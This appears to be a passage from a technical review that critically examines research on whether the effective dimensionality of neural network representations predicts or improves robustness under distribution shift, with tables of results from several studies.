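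In a second comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on each collection, and a language model judged the two copies' answers to prompts that resemble AlpacaFarm. The copy trained on Anthropic-HH won 14% of the time at an early checkpoint and 9% at a late one. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but they had also seen more text, which could make a model harder to fine-tune for other reasons. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with different ranks and the same amount of pretraining.

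After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in its answers. The experiment did not involve a distribution shift, so whether a lower effective rank makes the model more robust to unfamiliar prompts remains untested.

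Studies of the weights suggest that a spectrum can miss changes in OOD performance. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares weight matrices before and after training in Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the singular values and only slightly rotated the main singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that models lose OOD ability during supervised fine-tuning and recover it during reinforcement learning. Both changes tracked the rotation of the singular directions rather than the singular values, and no measure of effective dimensionality registers that rotation.

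### Predicting the gap from weights alone

In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict robustness from models' published weights, without running the models on any data. They collected 116 models for text, images, speech, proteins, DNA and time series. For each one, they trained a linear probe on a source dataset and tested it on a shifted one. They measured robustness by the gap in accuracy between the two datasets, so a model that does equally badly on both counts as robust.

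The paper divides the models into 15 groups by architecture and training objective. Some groups also differ by type of data, with BERT-style models for text, proteins and DNA in separate groups. Within each group, the paper uses the weight statistic that correlates best with the gap. In three groups this is the average stable rank of the weight matrices. In five others it depends only on the matrices' Frobenius norms, which measure how large the weights are, not how widely their variation spreads. The paper's success therefore only partly supports using effective dimensionality to predict the gap.

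| Grouping of the 116 models | Number of groups | Mean absolute correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 0.245 |
| By training objective | 4 | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 8 | 0.745 |
| By architecture and objective | 15 | 0.824 |
| By architecture and objective, using parameter count | 15 | 0.686 |

Bae and colleagues attribute the low pooled correlation to opposite relationships in different groups of models cancelling out. Average stable rank correlated positively with the gap among BERT-style text models (0.81) but negatively among BERT-style protein models (−0.89). The pooled correlation also combines results from different tests. The image models faced heavy noise, most text models faced a harder set of sentence pairs, and the protein models faced a different protein family. A 20-point gap means something different on each test, so even a perfect measure of robustness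 might correlate poorly with the pooled gaps.

### What small groups and free choices can produce

The groups contain only 5 to 16 models, and choosing the best of many statistics in a small group produces high correlations by chance. With eight models, about the average here, and ten independent statistics unrelated to the gap, the largest absolute rank correlation would typically be about 0.7. The real statistics are not independent, so the chance level is somewhat lower, but 0.824 is still much less impressive compared with that level than with zero. Smaller groups also make chance correlations larger, which favours finer groupings.

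Each correlation is the median of the correlations computed with one model left out at a time. This shows that no single model is responsible for the result, but it does not test prediction, because all the models contributed to the choice of statistic. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values do not correct for this choice. Multiplying the p-values by ten as a rough correction leaves five of the 15 groups below 0.05, one of them only barely.

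Other choices favoured the result. Bae and colleagues left out DistilBERT, two small protein models and a DNA model because each broke the pattern in its group. They also left out a group of DNA models because its correlation, 0.70, was not statistically significant, but two of the 15 groups they kept did not have significant correlations either.

Parameter count had no such advantage, since it is a single quantity fixed in advance, yet it reached 0.686. It matched or beat the chosen statistic in six groups. Three of the six each contain a single language model family in five sizes (Mamba, Mamba-2 or RWKV), and in all three the gap increased with every step up in size. Any statistic that rises or falls steadily with size would get a perfect correlation there, so these groups can't be used to tell whether the spectrum predicts the gap better than size does.

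Bae and colleagues count their statistic as at least equal to parameter count in 13 groups, partly because they discount groups where the correlation with size has the opposite sign to the one their theory predicts. Among vision transformers trained with labels, parameter count had a correlation of −0.95 with the gap, compared with 0.71 for their statistic. Larger models in this group therefore tended to lose less accuracy, which could still help someone choose a vision transformer for noisy images.

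A fairer comparison is between parameter count and a single spectral statistic applied to every group. The best of these, average stable rank, reached 0.724. This reduces the lead over parameter count from 0.14 to 0.04, and average stable rank still benefits from being selected as the best of several candidates. Using it would also require knowing the sign of its correlation in each group. Bae and colleagues do not compare their statistics with ID accuracy, the strongest simple predictor in most earlier studies, or report partial correlations that control for size.

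### Predictions logged in advance

Bae and colleagues recorded their chosen statistic and its expected direction for three new families of models before measuring the outcome, which kept them from choosing a statistic afterwards. They report that the direction was correct in all three.

The most substantial test involved 11 models of electrical brain recordings. The chosen statistic, a ratio of noise to signal in the weights, correlated with the gap at 0.82, in the expected direction. These 11 do not include LUNA-base, which had the smallest gap despite a high value of the statistic. Bae and colleagues suggest that LUNA-base was an exception because it had more training data.

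The other two families contain two models each, so a random guess about which is more robust would be right half the time. For the DNA model Evo 2, the version with 7 billion parameters was more robust than the one with 1 billion, as predicted, but most people would have guessed the same from the sizes. The comparison also used loss on the DNA of other species instead of an accuracy gap.

For AMPLIFY, a protein model, the logged predictions contradicted each other. The first, based on the direction of the statistic, was that the larger version would be more robust than the smaller one. The second, based on how the versions ranked among other protein models, was that the larger would be "fragile" and the smaller average. The larger version's gap was 0.13 and the smaller one's was 0.27, so the first prediction was right. Bae and colleagues attribute the second prediction's error to differences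 in architecture within the group. If so, a group may need to be divided again whenever a new architecture appears, which limits the method's usefulness for new models.

### Why a higher stable rank might widen the gap

Bae and colleagues also prove a theorem about the representations themselves. Under six assumptions, if two models come from the same group, the one whose representations have the higher stable rank has the larger accuracy gap. The theorem concerns the gap for a fixed task, and its assumptions restrict it to one way of raising the stable rank, so it does not necessarily contradict the finding that more dimensions help image networks on new classes.

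Let F be the matrix of representations on the source data, x_k its squared singular values, and ε the penalty of a ridge probe. The theorem approximates the probe's margin, measured relative to the size of its weights, by

G = √a · M/√N,  M = Σ x_k/(x_k + ε),  N = Σ x_k/(x_k + ε)²

where a is a constant. M measures how well the probe separates the classes, and N measures the squared size of its weights. With ε = 0.1, a strong direction with x = 1 adds 0.91 to M and 0.83 to N. A weak direction with x = 0.01 adds only 0.09 to M but the same 0.83 to N, because the probe needs a large weight to use it. Weak directions therefore make the probe more sensitive to noise without separating the classes much better.

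The table shows the formula's results for two ways of adding more directions to three strong ones. The last column is the error that Gaussian noise would cause among inputs the probe classified correctly before the shift, with a and the noise variance both equal to 1.

| Squared singular values | Stable rank | G | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 4.2% |
| With ten more of 0.01 | 3.1 | 1.11 | 13.4% |
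| With one more of 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.3% |

Adding ten weak directions triples the error but hardly changes the stable rank, while adding one strong direction lowers the error and raises the stable rank much more. The theorem covers only the first case, because its first assumption is that the second model has extra variance in many weak directions. Bae and colleagues state that an arbitrary change in stable rank need not cause fragility. This is a serious limitation for predicting robustness, since the stable rank alone cannot be used to tell which case applies.

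The remaining assumptions are also strong:

- The strong directions are nearly the same in both models.
- The probe's class contrasts depend equally on every direction, on average, including the weak ones.
- Nearly every input has a margin close to G.
- The shift adds Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction, and the same amount in both models.
- The inputs that violate the margin condition are too few to reverse the result.

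A shift that reverses a spurious correlation violates the assumption about noise, because it moves the representations in a systematic direction. Real labels also rarely depend equally on all directions, and in earlier theoretical work, the alignment between the labels and these directions determines whether a broader spectrum helps or hurts.

To connect the weights to the representations, Bae and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified network without nonlinear functions, whose inputs vary about equally in all directions. For BERT-style models, their analysis allows a higher average rank in the weights to go with either a higher or a lower stable rank in the representations. The correlations with weight statistics therefore do not test the theorem, since either sign is compatible with it. The paper's explanation also describes time-series models with a higher average stable rank as more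 robust, but the reported correlation with the gap is +0.71, which means they were less robust.

### The truncation experiment

To test the theorem more directly, Bae and colleagues kept only the strongest r directions in the representations of 22 text models, which caps the stable rank at r, and measured the gap again. Over 1,232 such changes, the gap tended to grow with the number of directions kept, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Keeping 64 directions reduced the gap by 24% while the models retained 87.5% of their in-distribution accuracy.

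The gap between ID and OOD accuracy can narrow because OOD accuracy rises or because ID accuracy falls, and the loss of ID accuracy here is large enough to explain the whole effect. Suppose a model that chooses among three answers has 70% ID accuracy but only 33.3% OOD accuracy, which is chance level. The gap is 36.7 points. If truncation keeps 87.5% of the ID accuracy, ID accuracy falls to 61.3%. The gap then shrinks by 24%, to 27.9 points, even if OOD accuracy stays at 33.3%.

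In a related experiment on 13 text models, Bae and colleagues removed directions from the layers that their statistic identified as fragile. OOD accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, but ID accuracy fell by 30.8 points. When they chose the layers at random, OOD accuracy rose by 0.3 points and ID accuracy fell by 33.0. The statistic may help to select layers, but few users would give up that much ID accuracy for either gain.

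In another experiment, Bae and colleagues altered the weights or activations of selected layers in RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 and measured the stable rank of the representations. The gap narrowed in both models, but the stable rank rose, whereas the theorem would predict a fall. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the stable rank is responsible for the narrower gap, or separated the narrowing from the loss of ID accuracy.

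## Changing the spectrum to improve robustness

Researchers can also change the spectrum on purpose and test whether robustness changes with it. This matters because the spectrum can predict robustness without affecting it, for example if weight decay changes both.

### What an intervention can show

Changing the spectrum tests whether it affects robustness only if little else changes with it. In a trained network, rescaling some directions of the representation and adjusting the readout's weights to match changes the spectrum alone, but it leaves every prediction unchanged. The spectrum matters only if the readout doesn't compensate, for example because a penalty limits its weights or it stays fixed while the representation changes.

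Changing the spectrum during training makes the effect of dimensionality harder to isolate, because the features and the ID accuracy usually change too. If dimensionality explains a gain in robustness, a larger change in dimensionality should generally bring a larger gain, and two methods that change it equally should help about equally. Few published experiments allow both comparisons.

### Penalties that spread or concentrate variance

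One way to spread variance is to reward a high log-determinant of the covariance matrix C during training:

ln det C = Σ ln λᵢ = 2 Σ ln σ_d + ln det R

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C, σ_d is the standard deviation of activation d, and R is the correlation matrix. A small increase in λᵢ raises the sum by that increase divided by λᵢ, so the same increase has 400 times the effect along a direction with variance 0.01 as along one with variance 4. If the total variance is fixed, the log-determinant is highest when all eigenvalues are equal. For a total of 8, it is 2.08 for the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 and 2.77 for 2, 2, 2, 2.

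Giving each activation more variance raises the log-determinant, and so does making the activations less correlated. The right-hand side of the formula separates these two effects. Two activations with a correlation of 0.9 have ln det R = −1.66, and removing the correlation raises this to 0. Other penalties encourage higher entropy, which measures how spread out the representations are. For Gaussian data, entropy is half the log-determinant plus a constant.

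Truncation, which keeps only the directions with the most variance, has the opposite effect. It narrowed the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy in foundation models, but a loss of ID accuracy could explain this. A penalty can also push the spectrum toward a particular shape, such as the 1/n spectrum that made some small networks more resistant to adversarial attacks in experiments by Nassar and colleagues.

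### Separate layers for transfer and detection

Neural collapse seems to help a network detect unfamiliar inputs but hurt its transfer to new classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, therefore use different layers for the two tasks. They use the representation from the encoder, the main part of the network, for transfer, and a two-layer projector between the encoder and the readout for detection.

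To limit collapse in the encoder, they add an entropy penalty to the training loss:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ ln minᵢ ‖ẑₙ − ẑᵢ‖

where ẑₙ is the n-th representation in a batch of N, rescaled to length 1, and the minimum is over the other representations in the batch. The penalty pushes each image away from its nearest neighbour, most strongly when the two are very close. To encourage collapse in the projector, they fix its weights in a symmetric pattern modelled on the arrangement of fully collapsed class means, and rescale its outputs to equal length.

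The networks were trained on ImageNet-100 and tested on eight other datasets, including birds, aircraft, flowers and pets. Transfer error is the error of a probe on the encoder. The false positive rate here is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar. Each table cell compares an ordinary network with one trained by the new method.

| Network | ID error | Transfer error | False positive rate |
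|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 12.2% → 12.6% | 49.5% → 41.9% | 94.9% → 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.4% → 16.1% | 49.4% → 47.7% | 97.4% → 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 31.8% → 32.0% | 52.7% → 52.6% | 90.2% → 83.2% |

Detection improved in all three networks, but the two ordinary convolutional networks still did no better than guessing, with rates of about 95% or more. Transfer improved substantially only in the VGG17.

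Even there, the entropy penalty explains only part of the improvement. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other images in the batch, with group normalisation, which uses only the image itself. When they removed only the penalty, the VGG17's transfer error rose from 41.9% to 44.6%. When they kept the penalty but went back to batch normalisation, it rose to 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's error.

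The two changes increased collapse by similar amounts. NC1, which is lower when classes collapse more, fell from 2.18 to 1.31 without the penalty and to 1.40 with batch normalisation. But one change worsened transfer by 2.7 points and the other by 10.1, which suggests that weaker collapse is not the only reason for better transfer. Doubling the penalty's strength raised NC1 to 2.86 but made transfer slightly worse.

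Results for the penalty were better in a smaller experiment, in which Harun and colleagues trained VGG17s without a projector on ten ImageNet classes and varied only the penalty's strength.

| Strength of penalty | Effective rank | ID error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,212 | 9.2% | 77.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,964 | 9.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 3,171 | 10.2% | 67.9% |
| 0.6 | 3,761 | 12.0% | 65.2% |
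| 1.0 | 4,815 | 12.8% | 65.0% |

Transfer improved at every step while ID accuracy fell, so better classification doesn't explain the better transfer. But the first step raised the rank by 34% and lowered the transfer error by 8.9 points, while the last raised the rank by 28% and lowered the error by only 0.2 points. The encoder's output has 512 activations after averaging over image positions, so these ranks must come from a larger set of activations, probably those before averaging. The penalty also separates images whether or not they spread into new directions, and that separation alone could help a probe.

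The explanation that collapse improves detection has a similar weakness. Fixing the projector's weights instead of training them lowered the VGG17's false positive rate from 74.0% to 65.1%. It also lowered NC1, as intended (a lower NC1 means more collapse). In ViT-Tiny, however, detection improved even though the new method's projector was less collapsed than the ordinary network (NC1 of 2.75 against 2.47).

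### Networks that combine video and sound

A penalty on the spectrum can also help when the classes stay the same and the domain changes. In *MER-DG*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) study networks that recognise actions from several kinds of input, each with its own encoder. In a quiet home kitchen, the sound of chopping coincides exactly with the movement of the knife. A noisy commercial kitchen would disrupt this coincidence, but a network trained on the combined input can rely on it and neglect features that would work in both kitchens.

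Their penalty uses both parts of the log-determinant formula. One term raises the standard deviation of any activation for which it is below 1, and the other rewards a high ln det R. They apply both terms to each encoder separately. The main tests use EPIC-Kitchens, with eight actions filmed in three kitchens, and HAC, with seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures. The networks train on two domains and are tested on the third, which they have not seen in training.

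With video and sound, the penalty raised average accuracy in the new domain from 59.1% to 62.8% on EPIC-Kitchens and from 63.7% to 71.4% on HAC. The accuracy gap on EPIC-Kitchens narrowed because OOD accuracy rose, while ID accuracy hardly changed, going from 77.2% to 76.9%. The gains were smaller for two methods already designed for new domains, averaging 2.2 and 1.1 points. Ordinary regularisation helped less than the penalty on EPIC-Kitchens, with label smoothing gaining the most at 1.1 points.

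The effective rank, computed from singular values, rose from 236 to 290 in the video encoder and from 144 to 204 in the sound encoder. To test whether the extra directions carried more information about the kitchen, Yarici and AlRegib trained a classifier to identify the kitchen from each encoder's representations. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 79.6% for video and from 67.1% to 62.6% for sound. This suggests that the new directions weren't mainly about the kitchen, although the representations still contained a lot of information about it.

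Tested by itself in the new kitchen, a video encoder trained alone was 59.5% accurate and had an effective rank of 266. The penalised video encoder from the combined network had a higher rank, 290, but was 58.6% accurate. The sound encoders showed the same pattern. Adding the penalty to encoders trained alone changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Spreading the variance therefore doesn't seem to help in general, and probably helps in the combined network by counteracting a specific problem of joint training.

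The two terms of the penalty also affect the spectrum differently. On EPIC-Kitchens, the minimum standard deviation alone raised accuracy to 62.6%, almost as much as the full penalty, while the correlation term alone raised it to 61.2%. But a representation could satisfy the minimum standard deviation with a single effective dimension if every activation were a copy of the same signal with variance 1. In the two specialised methods, the correlation term helped slightly more than the minimum standard deviation.

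The correlation term is also less direct than its formula suggests, because a batch contains only 48 clips. The correlation matrix therefore has at most 47 nonzero eigenvalues, although the sound encoder has 512 activations and the video encoder 2,304. A small constant keeps the logarithm finite along the remaining directions. In effect, the term pushes the 47 eigenvalues towards equality, which happens when all the clips in the batch are equally far apart. Like the nearest-neighbour penalty, it separates individual examples, including those of the same class.

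Yarici and AlRegib also added random noise to the video encoder's output. At the higher noise level, the ordinary network lost 8.0 points of accuracy and the penalised network lost 6.6. But the minimum standard deviation may have made the penalised network's activations larger, and noise of a fixed size does less harm to larger activations, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of the number of dimensions.

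### Large learning rates and compressible networks

Some results seem to favour fewer dimensions. Barsbey and colleagues found that a large learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, makes networks more robust to spurious correlations and easier to compress. They trained ResNet-18s on digits whose colour matched the label in all but 2.5% of the training images, then tested them on digits whose colour was uninformative. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 92% and was higher at larger learning rates.

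Their main measure of compressibility is the share of test accuracy a network keeps after losing between 10% and 90% of its neurons or filters. This share also rose in the same networks, from an average of about 25% to 77%. They also measured how well the largest tenth of an input's activations approximates its whole representation. Neither measure is a property of the variance spectrum, so greater compressibility in this sense need not mean lower effective dimensionality. For example, suppose ten equally common inputs each activate a different one of ten neurons. Each representation is as sparse as possible, since one activation describes it completely, but the variance spreads equally over nine directions and the participation ratio is 9.

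Barsbey and colleagues explain the robustness by how a network learns from exceptions. The network learns early to use colour, which gives the right answer for most images and the wrong one for the exceptions. A large learning rate makes the class scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. With two classes and exceptions making up 2.5% of the images, the exceptions contribute 10% of the total loss when the two scores differ by 1 on every image, 62% when they differ by 3, and 99.9% when they differ by 9. The next training steps therefore mostly correct the reliance on colour, which is similar to the effect of giving the exceptions more weight.

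Several results suggest that compressibility accompanies this process but doesn't cause the robustness. Some learning rates were large enough to raise accuracy and make neurons easier to remove, but too small to make the activations sparser. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparse activations are a by-product. Averaging the weights of several trained networks also separated robustness from compressibility. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a high learning rate for about the first 1,000 steps and a low one afterward gave almost the full benefit.

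Compressibility can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, 2025) shows that compressible networks can have a few highly sensitive directions that an attacker can exploit. The analysis covers both spectral and neuron-level compressibility, and the weakness persisted under adversarial training. A network that concentrates its activity in fewer directions or neurons can therefore be more robust to one shift and less robust to another.

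### Changing only chosen directions

The penalties described so far treat all directions alike, so they can amplify noise along with useful features. Suppose a representation has two directions, each with a variance of 0.04, one encoding ear shape and the other noise. Raising both variances to 1 lets a ridge probe with a penalty of 1 recover 50% of ear shape's contribution to the label, up from 4%, but it also makes the noise just as easy to use. Raising only the first variance would avoid this, but it requires knowing which direction encodes ear shape.

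*Task-Relevant Covariance from Manifold Capacity Theory Improves Robustness in Deep Networks*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, was an early attempt to choose which directions to scale. It uses the same kind of theory as GLUE to find the points in each class that matter for telling classes apart, then computes a covariance matrix that emphasises them. Scaling representations along the resulting directions improved simulated accuracy under distribution shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adding a module based on this idea made a ResNet-18 competitive with much larger networks built for robustness. If the network was trained with the module in place, its features could also have changed, so the rescaling may not fully explain the improvement.

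One can also choose which directions to suppress. In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput (2026) proposes estimating how inputs will vary in use without a change of label, then training the encoder to respond less to those variations. If brightness will vary, training penalizes changes in the representation caused by brightness but not those caused by shape. On this view, data augmentation, adversarial training and several other methods are ways of estimating and suppressing the same nuisance variation. The approach depends on a good estimate of that variation, which the ordinary variance spectrum doesn't provide.

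### Correcting representations at test time

Khan, Syed and Bukhari (2026), in *Technical Note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry*, compare the two approaches in frozen networks, where no features can change. They compute a correction from a batch of unlabelled corrupted images and apply it to the representations. The readout stays fixed and assigns each image to the class whose reference vector is most similar to the image's representation.

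Covariance whitening gives the batch equal variance in all directions. The alternatives use the Fisher information matrix, which here measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the representation moves in each direction. With ten classes, this matrix is zero outside nine directions. Fisher whitening equalises the sensitivity along those nine, while Fisher alignment matches it to the sensitivity on clean images and leaves the other directions unchanged. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with moderate corruption.

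| Network | No correction | Covariance whitening | Fisher whitening | Fisher alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.5% | 49.5% | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| DINOv3 | 84.9% | 33.8% | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 36.4% | 81.3% | 82.0% |

Treating all directions alike severely hurt DINOv3 and CLIP, and it hurt both again on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures. The gains from alignment are much less certain. On ImageNet-C, alignment gained 2.4 points for ResNet-50, 0.3 for DINOv3 and 0.6 for CLIP, but in a second comparison on the same corruptions, the gains were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 points. Khan and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint in the second comparison, which could explain the difference for ResNet-50, but CLIP started from 78.7% both times. Covariance whitening helped ResNet-50 under all 14 conditions in the detailed results, although the table above shows a 19-point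 loss.

Whitening can reduce a probe's reliance on spurious features because the probe trains on the whitened representation. When the class vectors are fixed, however, they no longer match the whitened representations. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) measures the effect of this mismatch in two vision-language models, which use text to define their classes. Correcting both the image representations and the class vectors raised average accuracy by 2.1 and 1.9 points. Correcting only the image representations raised it by 0.6 and 0.8 points, and correcting only the class vectors had little effect.

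A mismatch alone therefore can't explain CLIP's loss of 42 points. Poor estimates of the smallest variances may also contribute, because whitening divides by them and amplifies any error. *Covariance-aware Scoring* adds a constant to each variance, which limits the amplification. In its simulations, the benefit grew as the variances became more unequal, then shrank as the estimates in low-variance directions became unreliable. The benefit also depended on how the covariance aligned with the classes.

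Severe corruption also limits how much a correction can help. For ResNet-50 on images with random noise, alignment gained 0.6 points at the mildest of five levels, 4.3 at the third and 1.2 at the fifth. Khan and colleagues suggest that mild noise leaves little to correct, while extreme noise destroys information that rescaling cannot restore.
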